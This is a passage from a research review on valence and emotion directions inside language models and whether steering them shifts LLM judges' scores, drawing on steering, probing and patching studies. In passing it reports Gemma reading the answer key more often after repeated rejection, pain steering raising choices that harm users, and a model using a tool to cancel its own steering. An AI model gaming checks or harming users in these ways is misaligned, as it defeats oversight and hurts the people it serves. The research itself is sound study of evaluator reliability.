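In a stronger test, of preferences, the researchers wrote 64 activities and asked Claude to choose between every two of them, in both orders. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. An activity's score correlated 0.71 with activation along the "blissful" vector and −0.74 with activation along the "hostile" vector.

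The researchers then added an emotion vector to the tokens of half the activities and left the rest alone. "Blissful" raised the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. Under the standard Elo formula, an option that leads by d points wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A gain of 212 points would raise the steered activity's chance of being chosen from 50% to 77%, and a loss of 303 points would lower it from 50% to 15%. The researchers tried 35 vectors, and those that had predicted preferences best also changed them most (r = 0.85).

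The steering changed how Claude represented the options, so the result is best read as an effect of content valence, in which an activity becomes more attractive when it seems more blissful. But the added vectors were half as long as a typical hidden state, so ordinary differences in tone may have much smaller effects.

The result also depends on where in the text emotional activity is measured. The researchers wrote eight prompts in which the user's feelings differ from those a good reply would express, such as a cheerful plan to drive all night without sleep. Activity at the end of the user's message barely correlated with activity just before Claude's reply (r = 0.11). The later measurement predicted the emotion in the reply better, with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the earlier one. In an LLM judge, activity measured on the answer being graded would probably reflect that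 answer's tone, while activity measured just before the grade might reflect the tone of the judge's planned remarks.

### A replication in Llama

Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated these experiments on Llama 3.1 8B with the same numbers of emotions, topics and stories, and most of the results held. The vectors identified the intended emotion in 9 of 12 scenarios that implied an emotion without naming it. The "content" vector had a correlation of 0.70 with the model's preferences among activities, and the "hostile" vector had a correlation of −0.71, both very close to the figures for Claude.

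The steering result reversed. Steering with vectors that had predicted a higher preference now lowered it slightly, and only 3 of 35 vectors shifted preferences in the expected direction. The correlation between prediction and effect was −0.962. The effects were tiny, at −4.6 Elo points for "content" and +0.7 for "hostile", in a model whose average scores for activity categories spanned 689 points.

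Hong attributes the reversal to the mix of activities. Positive steering raised the scores of helpful and engaging activities but lowered those of aversive, misaligned and unsafe ones by more, so the average fell. In an earlier, smaller run without misaligned or unsafe activities, all ten emotions had the expected effect. The vectors from the two runs were nearly the same (cosine 0.95), so a change in the vectors probably didn't cause the reversal. In Claude, positive emotion made the steered activities more attractive on average. If Hong's explanation is right, in Llama it instead made the model distinguish more sharply between acceptable and unacceptable activities.

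The results may also differ because Hong steered at one layer while Sofroniew and colleagues steered at several, and because Hong had to guess which activities the original study had steered. Whatever the reason, a vector that predicts preferences well in two models may control them in only one, so researchers need to repeat steering tests in each evaluator they study.

### Valence and arousal as coordinates

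Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, looked for valence and arousal directly, using GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that human raters had labelled with 27 emotions. For each emotion they took the average hidden state at the last token and subtracted the average for neutral comments. They also asked the model to rate each emotion word from −1 to +1 for valence and for arousal. They then ran principal component analysis on the 27 vectors and used ridge regression to find the combination of components that best matched the ratings. Ridge regression chooses the weights β that minimise

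‖Zβ − y‖² + λ‖β‖²

where Z holds each emotion's position on the components and y holds the ratings. The second term penalises large weights, which makes the fit less sensitive to noise. The valence axis is the sum of the components, each multiplied by its weight.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the first component alone correlated 0.89 with the valence ratings, but no single component correlated more than 0.54 with the arousal ratings. The regression raised the correlations to 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. These higher figures overstate the match, because a regression on several components can fit 27 points closely. A harder test compared the axes with human ratings of 44,728 English words. The valence axis correlated 0.71 with the ratings, accounting for about 50% of the variation, and the arousal axis correlated 0.23, accounting for about 5%. Sun and colleagues point out that arousal depends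 on context that an isolated word lacks.

Steering along the valence axis made the model's replies to neutral prompts more positive or more negative, by about 0.75 points on a five-point scale. Steering in either direction also made the text more intense. Strong valence steering in an evaluator will therefore probably change arousal as well, and in this study arousal gave cleaner control over refusal and sycophancy than valence did.

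The two-dimensional picture may be too simple. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on hidden states from Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to distinguish each pair of emotions, and used its accuracy as the distance between the two emotions. On a map drawn from these distances, neutral text lies at the point of a V, with positive emotions along one arm and negative emotions along the other. The map matched human ratings of valence and arousal in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32.

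When emotions are arranged in a V, a straight line from the negative arm to the positive one separates joy from anger but doesn't capture the intensity that strong emotions of both kinds share. This could matter for judges like those Ye and colleagues tested, which penalised all emotional answers, and negative ones most. If separate signals for intensity and valence produced that pattern, a search along a single good–bad line would find only part of the cause.

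A valence direction is also easy to find. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) recovered one from about 450 sentences grouped under nine emotion names, without labels for which emotions were positive. The same method found a valence axis in models of images, sound and human brain recordings. In the image model, the axis correlated 0.64 with people's ratings of 11,811 pictures. Since such different models share this axis, it is presumably a property of emotional material itself. An evaluator that understands emotional text very likely has it too, though these results don't show whether the evaluator's scores depend on it.

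Berg and Kaiser computed a valence direction separately in the pretrained version of OLMo-2-32B, an open model with published training checkpoints, and at three later stages of its training. The cosine similarity between any two of these directions was above 0.995. But Jhaveri and colleagues report from the same study that the pretrained model's choices barely depended on hidden valence, and that the dependence emerged during direct preference optimization (DPO). Preference training might likewise determine how much an inherited valence direction affects a reward model's scores.

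### Negative valence in earlier layers

In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) tested where in the network valence has its effect. The study used sets of three sentences: one with good news, one with bad news and one neutral. In one set, the speaker gets into a dream PhD program, is rejected from it, or receives an email about it. Venkatesh ran a model on the neutral sentence, replaced its hidden state at one layer with the state from the good-news or bad-news sentence, and measured the change in the model's next-word probabilities. This technique, called activation patching, shows which layer has the most influence on the reply.

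In three small models (1 to 3 billion parameters), bad news had its greatest effect 14% to 27% of the way through the network, and good news at 53% to 66%. Venkatesh suggests that a word like "rejected" is enough to identify bad news, while a warm reply requires a fuller understanding of what happened.

The measure's word choice weakens this conclusion. Venkatesh compared the probabilities of positive words, such as "congratulations" and "thrilled", with those of supposedly negative ones: "okay", "noted", "fine", "ordinary", "received" and "sorry". Only "sorry" is a natural response to bad news. The study may therefore have located the point where congratulatory words stop being likely, which could come before the point where sympathetic words become likely.

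The models distinguished good news from bad. In 69% to 85% of the sets, the good-news sentence raised the score and the bad-news sentence lowered it. Venkatesh compares this with a chance rate of 50%, which understates the result. If each sentence independently moved the score up or down at random, the pattern would appear only 25% of the time.

If the difference in depth is real, a direction taken from one layer might represent one half of the scale better than the other. Christian and colleagues found a similar imbalance in reward models. Most of them distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones when scoring answers to a prompt for the greatest thing ever. It would be worth testing the two halves of the scale separately.

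### How well things are going for the model

To find a direction for own-state valence, researchers need situations in which the model itself succeeds or fails. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov trained language models to navigate a maze designed to have no emotional associations. The tiles were emoji of office supplies. One emoji earned the model a reward, another earned it a penalty, and a third earned neither.

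The researchers averaged the hidden states for each outcome and compared each average with the other two. Writing R for the average for reward, P for punishment and N for neutral, the vectors were

v_reward = R − ½(P + N)

v_punish = P − ½(R + N)

The reward and punishment vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions, partly because each one subtracts half of the other outcome. Even if R, P and N formed an equilateral triangle, with no good–bad axis, the cosine between the two vectors would be −0.5. Subtracting only the neutral average is a fairer test, because the same triangle would then give R − N and P − N a cosine of +0.5. The researchers ran this version too, and the vectors were still opposed, which means that reward and punishment lie on opposite sides of neutral.

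The punishment vector made words about failure and impossibility more probable, and it aligned with the models' representations of negative emotions. On tasks unrelated to the maze, steering with it made the models describe themselves negatively, express uncertainty, refuse requests and backtrack excessively. The reward vector had the opposite effects. The same results appeared in models that had never been trained on the maze, so Han and colleagues conclude that the training used an existing axis.

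Values on the axis were also higher for right answers than for wrong ones on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, even at similar levels of confidence. If an evaluator has the same signal for answers it reads, some of the signal's influence on scores could reflect the quality of the answers.

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a similar direction in Qwen3-8B without training the model. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives only +1 or −1 as feedback. Once the player has worked out the rule, each new paragraph has a point where success is assured, such as when the dash appears. The value axis is the average hidden state of the tokens after that point minus the average before it. Later tokens also differ from earlier ones in other ways, such as position,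 so the contrast doesn't perfectly isolate success.

The axis nevertheless generalised to problems where position is an unlikely explanation. On questions from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, Qwen's value was lower in solutions where it changed its approach, and it dropped sharply just before words such as "Wait". Qwen was also given partial solutions and asked about the eventual answer. Steering towards high value made it say "yes" more often when asked whether the answer would be correct and less often when asked whether it would be incorrect, which rules out a general bias towards agreeing. This task is close to what an LLM judge does, except that Qwen was assessing its own work.

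The results on code show how such a signal could mislead a judge. Jiang and colleagues compared correct solutions to 225 programming problems with damaged versions. The axis separated them best when the researchers had shuffled the lines (Cohen's d of 1.05) or shortened the variable names to single characters (0.69). It was worse at detecting bugs and syntax errors. Since a program with single-letter names generally still works, a judge that relied heavily on this axis might penalise correct but hard-to-read code more than tidy code that is wrong.

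Preference training can change what the axis responds to. The researchers used DPO to train 50 copies of Qwen, each to choose a particular target word, such as "grapefruit", from lists of four or five. The target word had the highest value on its list in 21% of trials before training, which is close to chance, and in 36.2% afterwards. In ordinary sentences, the value of the target word rose about 25 times as much as that of other words.

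When the researchers asked 20 of these models to use their preferred word in variable names, the models wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, as they did when steered towards high value. A word with no bearing on a program's quality made the models act more confidently about the program. Although the study did not test this, a judge trained on preference pairs could acquire similar associations and then grade more confidently, or more generously, when an answer contains a feature that training happened to reward.

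A model's own-state valence can shift without steering, though Jhaveri and colleagues note that natural states are weaker than steered ones. When they repeatedly rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers, the model showed more signs of frustration and read the answer key 38 percentage points more often.

### Preferences that change with the persona

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks and let each model choose one to carry out. The 6,000 tasks included mathematics, creative writing, everyday questions and harmful requests. The researchers used these choices to estimate a utility for each task, which is a number on a common scale of preference, much like a reward model's score. They then fitted a linear probe to predict these utilities from the hidden state at the end of the request, and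 called the probe's weights the preference vector.

The probe's predictions for new tasks correlated 0.87 with utility in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen, and were nearly as accurate on topics absent from its training data. In Gemma, the researchers added the vector to one task's tokens and subtracted it from the other's. As they varied the amount from strongly negative to strongly positive, the model's probability of choosing the first task rose from about 1% to 99%. In a small pilot on Qwen, steering had almost no effect, even though the probe was more accurate there.

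Such a vector could track pleasant content, since harmful requests are usually unpleasant to read. To check, Gilg and colleagues had Gemma read responses that fulfilled 500 harmful requests, along with responses to harmless versions of the same requests. In the model's default role, the harmful responses scored 4.52 lower on average than the harmless ones. After a prompt told Gemma to play a sadistic character, they scored 1.15 higher. The responses were the same in both conditions, so their pleasantness can't explain the change.

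The researchers also fitted a probe to a separate text-encoding model to test whether a description of the conversation was enough to produce the reversal. This probe scored the harmful responses 3.23 lower in the default role and 1.01 lower for the evil character, so the gap narrowed but did not reverse.

This is the clearest evidence that an evaluative direction can diverge from content valence, but the full reversal happened only in Gemma, and only at the end of a completed response. In Gemma at the end of the request, and in Qwen at both points, the gap shrank without changing sign. A different prompt, for a persona that claims to have subjective experience, also shrank the gap in Gemma without reversing it.

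Milder prompts had similar effects for particular topics. After being told "you adore cheese", both models became more likely to choose tasks about cheese, and the probe's scores closely tracked the changes (r ≈ 0.95). An LLM judge's rubric also contains instructions about what to value, so the same vector might favour kind answers under one rubric and harsh ones under another. That would make it an unreliable measure of positive tone.

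As in the maze study by Li and colleagues, steering and removal had different effects. Adding the preference vector controls Gemma's choices almost completely, but deleting it from the hidden states left 98% to 99% of choices unchanged. Deleting a random direction left 75% to 96% unchanged. Gemma can evidently choose without the vector, and Gilg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that many directions contribute to the choice. They also note that removing one direction from a 5,376-dimensional space may be too small a change to matter.

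### One direction or several?

Most of the published comparisons are between directions that measure the same kind of valence.

| Directions compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Valence at four stages of training (Berg and Kaiser) | Above 0.995 |
| Valence fitted to human ratings and to the model's own ratings (Sun and colleagues) | Above 0.90 |
| Preference vectors with and without one source of tasks (Gilg and colleagues) | 0.71 to 0.96 |
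| Preference vectors for seven different personas (Gilg and colleagues) | 0.09 on average, 0.31 at most |

Few studies compare different kinds of valence direction. Han and colleagues found that their punishment vector aligned with negative emotions, which connects own-state valence to content valence. Jiang and colleagues describe the value axis as related to that welfare axis because the two have similar effects. Lu and colleagues' valence–assent axis, derived from stated opinions, is another candidate for a general direction.

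The low figure for personas may look like proof of separate signals, but cosine similarity can be misleading for probes. Let w₁ and w₂ be the weights of two probes, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which records how their components vary together. The correlation between the probes' predictions is

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

Two probes can have a cosine of 0 and still make similar predictions if the features they read are correlated. Suppose one component of the hidden state represents warmth, another represents politeness, and the two correlate 0.9 across a set of answers. A probe that reads only the first component is orthogonal to one that reads only the second, but their predictions also correlate 0.9. Something like this seems to happen with the personas. In all 42 pairings, a probe trained on one persona predicted another's preferences better than the similarity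 between their preferences would suggest. By the same reasoning, a reward model's scores could rise and fall with valence even if its output weights were almost orthogonal to a valence direction.

Steering gives better evidence that the preference vector and the value axis differ. In Gemma, adding the preference vector to a task's tokens made the model choose that task. In Qwen3-8B, adding the value axis to an option's tokens did not make the model choose it more often. Jiang and colleagues infer that the axis reflects the model's confidence in its own course of action rather than the appeal of an option. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the two experiments used different models and steering with the preference vector also failed in the larger Qwen.

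The value axis doesn't track how pleasant a subject is either. Among real user prompts, requests such as extracting a company's figures from a passage in a fixed format scored highest. "Is Taiwan China?" and a request for a synopsis of *Swan Lake* scored among the lowest.

Models may also represent different negative states differently. *The Pain Axis* (2026), by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, reports a direction in 25 open models that separates descriptions of pain from those of fear, sadness and other negative emotions. According to a summary by Jhaveri and colleagues, steering along this direction raised the share of choices that harmed the user from 0–4% to 25–75%, while a fear vector of the same length had no such effect. A single negative direction would not explain that difference. According to *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), the models also did not report the injected state when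 asked, so asking an evaluator about its state would be a poor substitute for measuring it.

Word choice alone could explain part of the pain result. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the analysis with fixed word vectors, which represent each word the same way in every context. Averages of these vectors also separated pain from matched controls, because the sentences were written to differ in that way. The language models separated pain from intense positive experiences better than the word vectors did. Word vectors also could not have reproduced the effects of steering, which remain the better evidence for a distinct direction.

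Other results support a more general signal. *Value Entanglement* (2026) built directions for moral, grammatical and economic value, and tested whether sentences' positions along them were correlated. In some models, morally better sentences also scored higher on the economic direction. Sentiment did not explain the correlation, so these models seem to represent some shared notion of "good" beyond positive sentiment.

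Gilg and colleagues found a general component in preference too. After removing the preference vector from Gemma's hidden states, they trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe predicted choices among familiar topics almost as well as the original, but its accuracy on new topics collapsed, so most of the information that generalised had been in the preference vector.

Even so, a second direction predicted how preferences changed between personas nearly as well, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58 for the first. Li and colleagues also found that late layers in Qwen3-4B represented good and bad outcomes differently depending on how the model had learned of them, rather than converging on a single axis.

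These results fit a set of overlapping directions better than a single general direction or several unrelated ones, so researchers testing an evaluator should not assume that a result for one direction holds for the others. If removing a direction built from emotional stories leaves a judge's scores unchanged, that is evidence that the scores don't depend on that representation of content valence at that layer. They might still depend on a representation of how well the judge's own work is going, or on a preference that reverses when the rubric is reversed.

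## Does changing an evaluator's internal valence change its scores?

Steering an LLM judge can change its scores by about 3% to more than a third of the grading scale. However, the two studies that steered judges during grading used directions for character traits and specific biases, not valence alone. The best evidence on valence itself comes from models choosing between two meaningless labels, a task very different from grading. None of these experiments involved a reward model.

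### Graders steered along character traits

In *Persona Matters*, Wu and Henriksson (2026) steered three open models that were grading short answers to school questions. The ten science and English questions came from a public set for grades 8 to 10, and each had a rubric with a top score of 2 or 3.

The researchers computed a vector for each of seven traits: evil, apathetic, hallucinating, humorous, impolite, optimistic and sycophantic. They prompted a model to answer 20 questions in a way that showed the trait, then in a way that showed its opposite (good, empathetic, factual, serious, polite, pessimistic or candid), and took the difference of means between the two sets of replies. While the model graded, they added or subtracted twice this vector at a layer about halfway through the network. Adding the "evil" vector made the grader evil, and subtracting it made the grader good.

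The three models also wrote the answers, 1,500 each, many while steered. Every version of every grader then marked all 4,500. Because the answers were the same each time, any change in the average score relative to the unsteered grader was evaluative bias. The table gives the largest shifts, with scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Grader | Unsteered average | Most lenient version | Harshest version |
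|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.760 | Good (+0.029) | Impolite (−0.028) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.709 | Optimistic (+0.023) | Humorous (−0.030) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.525 | Good (+0.233) | Factual (−0.101) |

In all three models, evil and impolite graders gave lower scores, and good and optimistic graders gave higher ones. On a three-point question, the shifts amount to less than a tenth of a point in the Qwen models and at most about 0.7 points in gpt-oss-20b. The pattern of shifts across traits correlated only moderately between models (0.50 to 0.57), so Wu and Henriksson call the link with valence suggestive.

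The researchers attribute the larger effects in gpt-oss-20b to its mixture-of-experts architecture, in which only part of the network processes each token. However, they did not rescale the vectors to a common length, so some models and traits may have been steered more strongly than others. Another possible reason is that the unsteered gpt-oss-20b scored answers near the middle of the scale, which left more room for its scores to rise.

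The Qwen models' average shifts are small, but their shifts on some questions are large. The gap between the most lenient and harshest versions of Qwen3-4B was 0.338, a third of the scale, on a question about censorship, but 0.021 on one about cell membranes. Across the models, English questions were 2.5 to 3 times as susceptible as science questions. Wu and Henriksson think this is because a tight factual rubric leaves a grader little discretion.

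Within each model, steering shifted scores by about the same amount for every style of answer. A uniform shift cancels when a judge compares two answers to the same question. It would matter more if a developer used a pass mark or compared scores across subjects.

The study has no random-direction control, so we don't know how much a random vector of the same length would have moved the scores. This matters because steering answer-writing models toward a trait and steering them toward its opposite often both made the answers worse. General damage to the model doesn't easily explain why the evil and good graders' scores moved in opposite directions, but a random vector could also raise scores when added and lower them when subtracted.

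### Valence or persona?

Two results don't fit a simple valence explanation. In gpt-oss-20b, the hallucinating grader was lenient (+0.142) and the factual grader was the harshest of all, though neither trait is especially pleasant or unpleasant. Wu and Henriksson suggest that a less factually reliable grader may miss errors. In Qwen3-32B, the humorous grader was the harshest, though jokes and puns are usually cheerful.

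A trait vector contains much more than valence. The "evil" prompt told the model to focus on "harming people and causing suffering", so the resulting vector could represent hostile aims, dark vocabulary or the general idea of a villain. An evil grader may give low marks because a villain would, even if its assessment of each answer is unchanged. Two tests could help separate valence from persona, but Wu and Henriksson ran neither. One would use characters whose mood and generosity diverge, such as a cheerful teacher with very high standards or a gloomy one who is kind to everybody. The other would delete the part of each trait vector that lies along a valence direction and check whether the rest still changes the grades.

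A direction built from good and bad news would be easier to interpret. When Venkatesh added a good-news direction to three small models as they processed 50 neutral prompts, their next-word predictions shifted towards positive words. Subtracting it shifted the predictions the other way on 70% to 84% of the prompts. The same direction might not affect the scores a model gives as an evaluator.

Even a clean emotion vector can have side effects largely unrelated to valence. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) used prompts, fine-tuning and vectors to induce various emotions in four models, then tested their answers for safety, truthfulness and fairness. Joy made models worse at handling false claims planted in a question, and anger made them more toxic but better at resisting attempts to extract private information. The models were answering questions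 rather than grading, but if joy makes a model less alert to false claims, a grader steered toward joy could be lenient because it misses mistakes rather than because it views the answers more favourably.

Their results also show how a steering experiment can miss an effect. With one emotion vector added at every layer, Llama 3.1 8B expressed the intended emotion in 72.7% of its free-form replies, but picked the matching emotion from a list only 1.7% of the time. With a different vector added at just two middle layers, the rates were 74.5% and 98.6%. Grading is more like picking from a list than writing freely, so a vector that visibly changes a judge's prose might not change its grades, even though a better-placed vector might.

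### Seven misleading cues

*Inside the Unfair Judge* is a much larger study of judges, and it includes random-direction controls. The researchers collected six models' answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks, covering subjects from school mathematics to medicine and social reasoning. They made a favourable and an adverse version of each answer for seven kinds of cue, such as a note about who wrote the answer. Seven judges, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, scored each answer from 1 to 10. The table shows the average score changes for Llama 3.1 8B, which gave the original answers a mean score of 5.84.

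| Cue | Favourable version | Change | Adverse version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other reviewers | Most rated it highly | −0.46 | Few rated it highly | −1.56 |
| Author | An LGBTQ+ advocate | −0.19 | A known extremist | −0.94 |
| Citations | An invented reference | +0.02 | "Citation needed" tags | −0.79 |
| Length | Slightly padded | +0.16 | Slightly shortened | −0.60 |
| Revision | Carefully revised | +0.77 | Raw AI output | −0.57 |
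| Source | GPT-4 | +0.01 | GPT-2 | −0.38 |
| Sentiment | Scholarly wording | +0.17 | Gloomy, sarcastic wording | −0.07 |

For all seven judges, adverse cues lowered scores far more than favourable cues raised them. The average penalty ranged from 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B, while the average gain ranged from 0.02 to 0.24, excluding the two favourable cues that lowered scores. With all seven favourable cues included, Llama 3.1 8B's average gain was 0.07. The difference between penalties and gains persisted when a stricter prompt lowered GPT-4.1's average score from about 8.5 to 5.5, so a lack of room at the top of the scale can't explain it.

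The researchers compare this to negativity bias in people. But some of the asymmetry may come from the cues rather than the judges, because the two versions of a cue were not equally strong. The adverse citation cue includes an explicit criticism, a note that no source supports the answer's claims, whereas one invented reference is only a weak reason to trust an answer.

Praise from other reviewers also lowered the scores Llama gave. A judge that simply rewarded positive signals would have raised them. Llama may have treated the praise as an attempt at manipulation, or as clutter that didn't belong in the answer.

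The small effect of sentiment is weaker evidence against valence bias than it first appears, because the study's "positive" rewrites did not test cheerfulness. One original answer explains that a man lying on moss and looking up at trees must be in a forest. The "positive" version says that moss and trees are "taxonomically associated with a forest biome", which is academic rather than cheerful. The negative version, with its "wretched, damp moss" and "miserable forest", is closer to negative valence, and it lowered the score by only 0.07 points. Human raters gave the sentiment rewrites 2.97 on a scale where 3 meant equal in quality to the originals.

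This is hard to reconcile with the results of Ye and colleagues, whose judges usually abandoned the better answer after a sad, angry or fearful rewrite. Their judges chose between two answers, and in a close comparison a small penalty to one can decide the result even if it is too small to change a score out of ten. The two studies also used different judges and rewrites. Neither gives a general figure for how much judges penalise negative wording.

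The study defines a judge's input as a question plus an answer, but its printed prompts have a place only for the answer. If the judges never saw the question, they would have had little besides presentation to base their scores on, which may have magnified the effect of every cue.

### Adding and subtracting the bias directions

The researchers recorded each judge's hidden state at the last token before the score, with and without each cue. They kept only the pairs in which the cue had moved the score by at least two points in the expected direction. They estimated a bias direction in two ways. First, they summarised the differences between the paired hidden states, for example by their mean or first principal component. Second, they fitted a boundary between the original answers and the cued answers furthest from them, and took the direction perpendicular to it. The two methods gave related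 but distinct directions, with cosine similarities of 0.55 to 0.65.

The researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B along these directions at a single layer. Adding a direction to the hidden states for original answers should reproduce the bias, and subtracting it from the hidden states for cued answers should undo it. They used the strongest steering at which the model still gave a valid score at least 93% of the time and the ranking of answers changed no more than it did with a written cue.

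They measured the result with the Wasserstein distance between two sets of scores. For whole-number scores from 1 to 10 this is

W₁ = |F(1) − G(1)| + |F(2) − G(2)| + … + |F(9) − G(9)|

where F(k) and G(k) are the shares of answers that score k or less before and after the change. If every answer loses exactly one point, W₁ is 1.

Adding the direction for unfavourable reviewers gave a distance of 3.43, compared with 1.66 for the written note. Across the six directions tested this way, steering had 1.8 to 2.4 times the effect of the corresponding text. For the three adverse cues tested, subtracting the direction closed 52% to 62% of the gap between the biased and original scores, and 45% to 54% on answers not used to estimate the direction. Asking a language model to rewrite the answer neutrally closed only 9% to 15%.

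Random directions of the same length, added at the same layers, gave average distances of only 0.14 to 0.31. The judge was therefore sensitive to these particular directions, not just to any disturbance. But random directions are a weak control here because the researchers had selected pairs by their change in score, as Liu and colleagues did when repairing reward models. A direction estimated from these pairs should shift scores even if it contains almost nothing specific to the cue.

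A separate test gives some evidence that the directions matter even without steering. The researchers measured how far each answer's hidden states lay along the directions, and used this to predict whether a cue would lower the answer's score by at least one point. On three benchmarks not used to build the predictor, it ranked a penalised answer above an unpenalised one 82% of the time. GPT-4o-mini, which saw only the text, did so 62% of the time. This shows that the directions carry information about the judge's errors, but not that the cues cause those errors through the directions.

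### One score direction or several?

The researchers tested whether all these bias directions were a single "lower the score" direction by replacing the direction for one adverse cue with the direction for another, at the same length and layer. If they were, the swap would make no difference.

| Adverse cue | Its own direction | Directions for other cues | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other reviewers | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
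| Author | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Citations | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Revision | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

The figures are Wasserstein distances. Swapped directions did much less than the matching ones, which tells against one shared score direction. They also did much more than random ones, so the directions overlap. For every cue, a swapped direction had about a third of the matching direction's effect beyond the random level. (The citation row is less reliable, because its first figure comes from a different layer and a different type of estimate.)

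The directions could share negative valence, since all four cues disparage the answer in some way. A simpler explanation is that the researchers swapped the directions at the last layer, where the hidden state directly determines the probability of each score. At that layer, any direction estimated from pairs with falling scores should point partly towards lower scores, whatever caused the fall. Swapping directions in earlier layers would help distinguish these explanations.

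The hidden states don't appear to lie along a line from good to bad either. On a two-dimensional map of a late layer, answers with favourable and adverse cues both lay far from the cluster of original answers. If valence were the main difference, we would expect them on opposite sides of that cluster. Such maps discard most of the information in the hidden states, so a valence direction could still be present among the smaller differences. The researchers estimated a sentiment direction but didn't steer along it.

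An LLM judge can use many of the same internal components for different tasks even if those tasks don't share a valence signal. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) studied five open models on five tasks: judging grammar, logical inference, sentence similarity, response quality and review sentiment. For each task, they compared inputs that deserved high and low ratings and estimated which connections inside the model carried the difference. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, at most 200 connections accounted for nearly all of the difference. In Gemma-3-12B, any two tasks shared about half or more of their components.

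In one example, Gemma read two matching descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake and rated their similarity at 3 out of 5. Steering along a single direction in one small component raised the rating to 4. The pleasantness of the scene does not affect how similar the descriptions are, so a signal that controls ratings need not represent valence. This result is compatible with the swap results because the same components can carry information along several directions.

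The same example shows how much an effect can depend on the reply format. When Feldhus and colleagues asked for a yes or no instead of a number, Gemma answered that the two descriptions were not similar. They argue that the models form a judgment in shared middle and late layers, then use separate components near the output to convert it into a rating or a label. A steering effect found with one format should therefore be checked in others.

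### Hidden valence and later choices

Berg and Kaiser used a direction closer to pure valence, built from passages about positive and negative experiences. They tested whether steering a model while it read one part of a conversation would affect a decision it made after the steering stopped.

The conversation had twelve turns, six in each of two "zones" with meaningless names, such as Zone K7. On each turn, the prompt placed the model in one of the zones and asked for a few sentences about the experience. Berg and Kaiser steered the model during its turns in one zone, then switched the steering off and asked which zone it wanted to continue in. Positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone, and negative steering made it less likely.

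Steering could have affected the model's choice by changing what it wrote. Under negative steering, one model described a zone with oppressive silence and flickering lights, then chose the other zone. To rule this out, Berg and Kaiser had the model write all its descriptions without steering, then ran the finished text through the model again, steering only while it processed the passages about one zone. A language model stores intermediate results for every token it reads in the KV (key–value) cache and uses them when it processes later tokens. The text was identical in every condition, and only these stored results differed.

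Berg and Kaiser measured the preference for the steered zone as

m = log P(steered zone) − log P(other zone)

and subtracted the value of m for the same text without steering. In one session with OLMo-2-32B, m was 1.78 without steering and 3.53 with it. If the two zones are the only options, that raises the probability of choosing the steered zone from σ(1.78) = 86% to σ(3.53) = 97%.

The effect was robust in five of seven models. In the other two, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, it was weak or inconsistent. Several controls support the view that valence was responsible:

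- When the question was which zone to avoid, the effect reversed in every model that had shown it. If steering had only made a zone's name more prominent, the model would have named that zone in answer to both questions.
- Directions for indoor or outdoor, large or small, and fast or slow had smaller effects than valence in the five models, at the same strength.
- Most models could still repeat the passages word for word about as accurately as before, so steering had not simply scrambled their record of the text.

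In three models, the effect was still detectable at 1/32 of full steering strength, roughly 1% to 2% of the size of a typical hidden state.

The valence seems to have attached to the zone rather than to the model's own state. In three models, steering during passages about a woman called Maya visiting the zones changed the model's choice 0.99 to 1.08 times as much as steering during passages about its own visits. The model also predicted that someone who had never been to either zone would share the preference. If judges behave similarly, negative valence while a judge reads one answer might make it rate that answer as bad, rather than put it in a bad state that lowers all its grades.

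In another experiment, OLMo-2-32B could use a tool to cancel steering. It did so on about 35% of turns under full negative steering, compared with 4% to 5% under positive steering and 7% under random steering. This difference looks more like a response to its own state, but the model could also read what it had written while steered and may have been reacting to that text.

### What this could mean for judges

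A judge often reads a lot of text, such as two long answers or the full record of an AI agent's work, before it gives a verdict. Berg and Kaiser's results suggest that valence represented early in this text could affect the verdict much later. An experiment that changes valence only at the token where the judge gives its score might therefore miss the effect, because the judge can still draw on what it stored while reading.

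In ordinary use, though, nobody steers a judge halfway through a document, so the same text produces the same stored results. There is no hidden influence separate from what the judge has read. The experiment shows that stored valence can affect a decision, though it doesn't show how much valence a judge stores when it reads a gloomy but accurate answer.

Choosing a zone is also much easier to influence than grading, because the zones had no merits to compare and a slight push could decide the choice. A judge has a rubric and an answer that may be plainly right or wrong. Wu and Henriksson's graders barely changed their scores on the cell membrane question, where the rubric was tight, and hidden valence might have equally little effect there. A version of Berg and Kaiser's experiment could test this by steering a judge while it reads one of two answers, then turning the steering off and asking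 which answer is better. Repeating the test with pairs further apart in quality would show how large a difference the steering can overcome.

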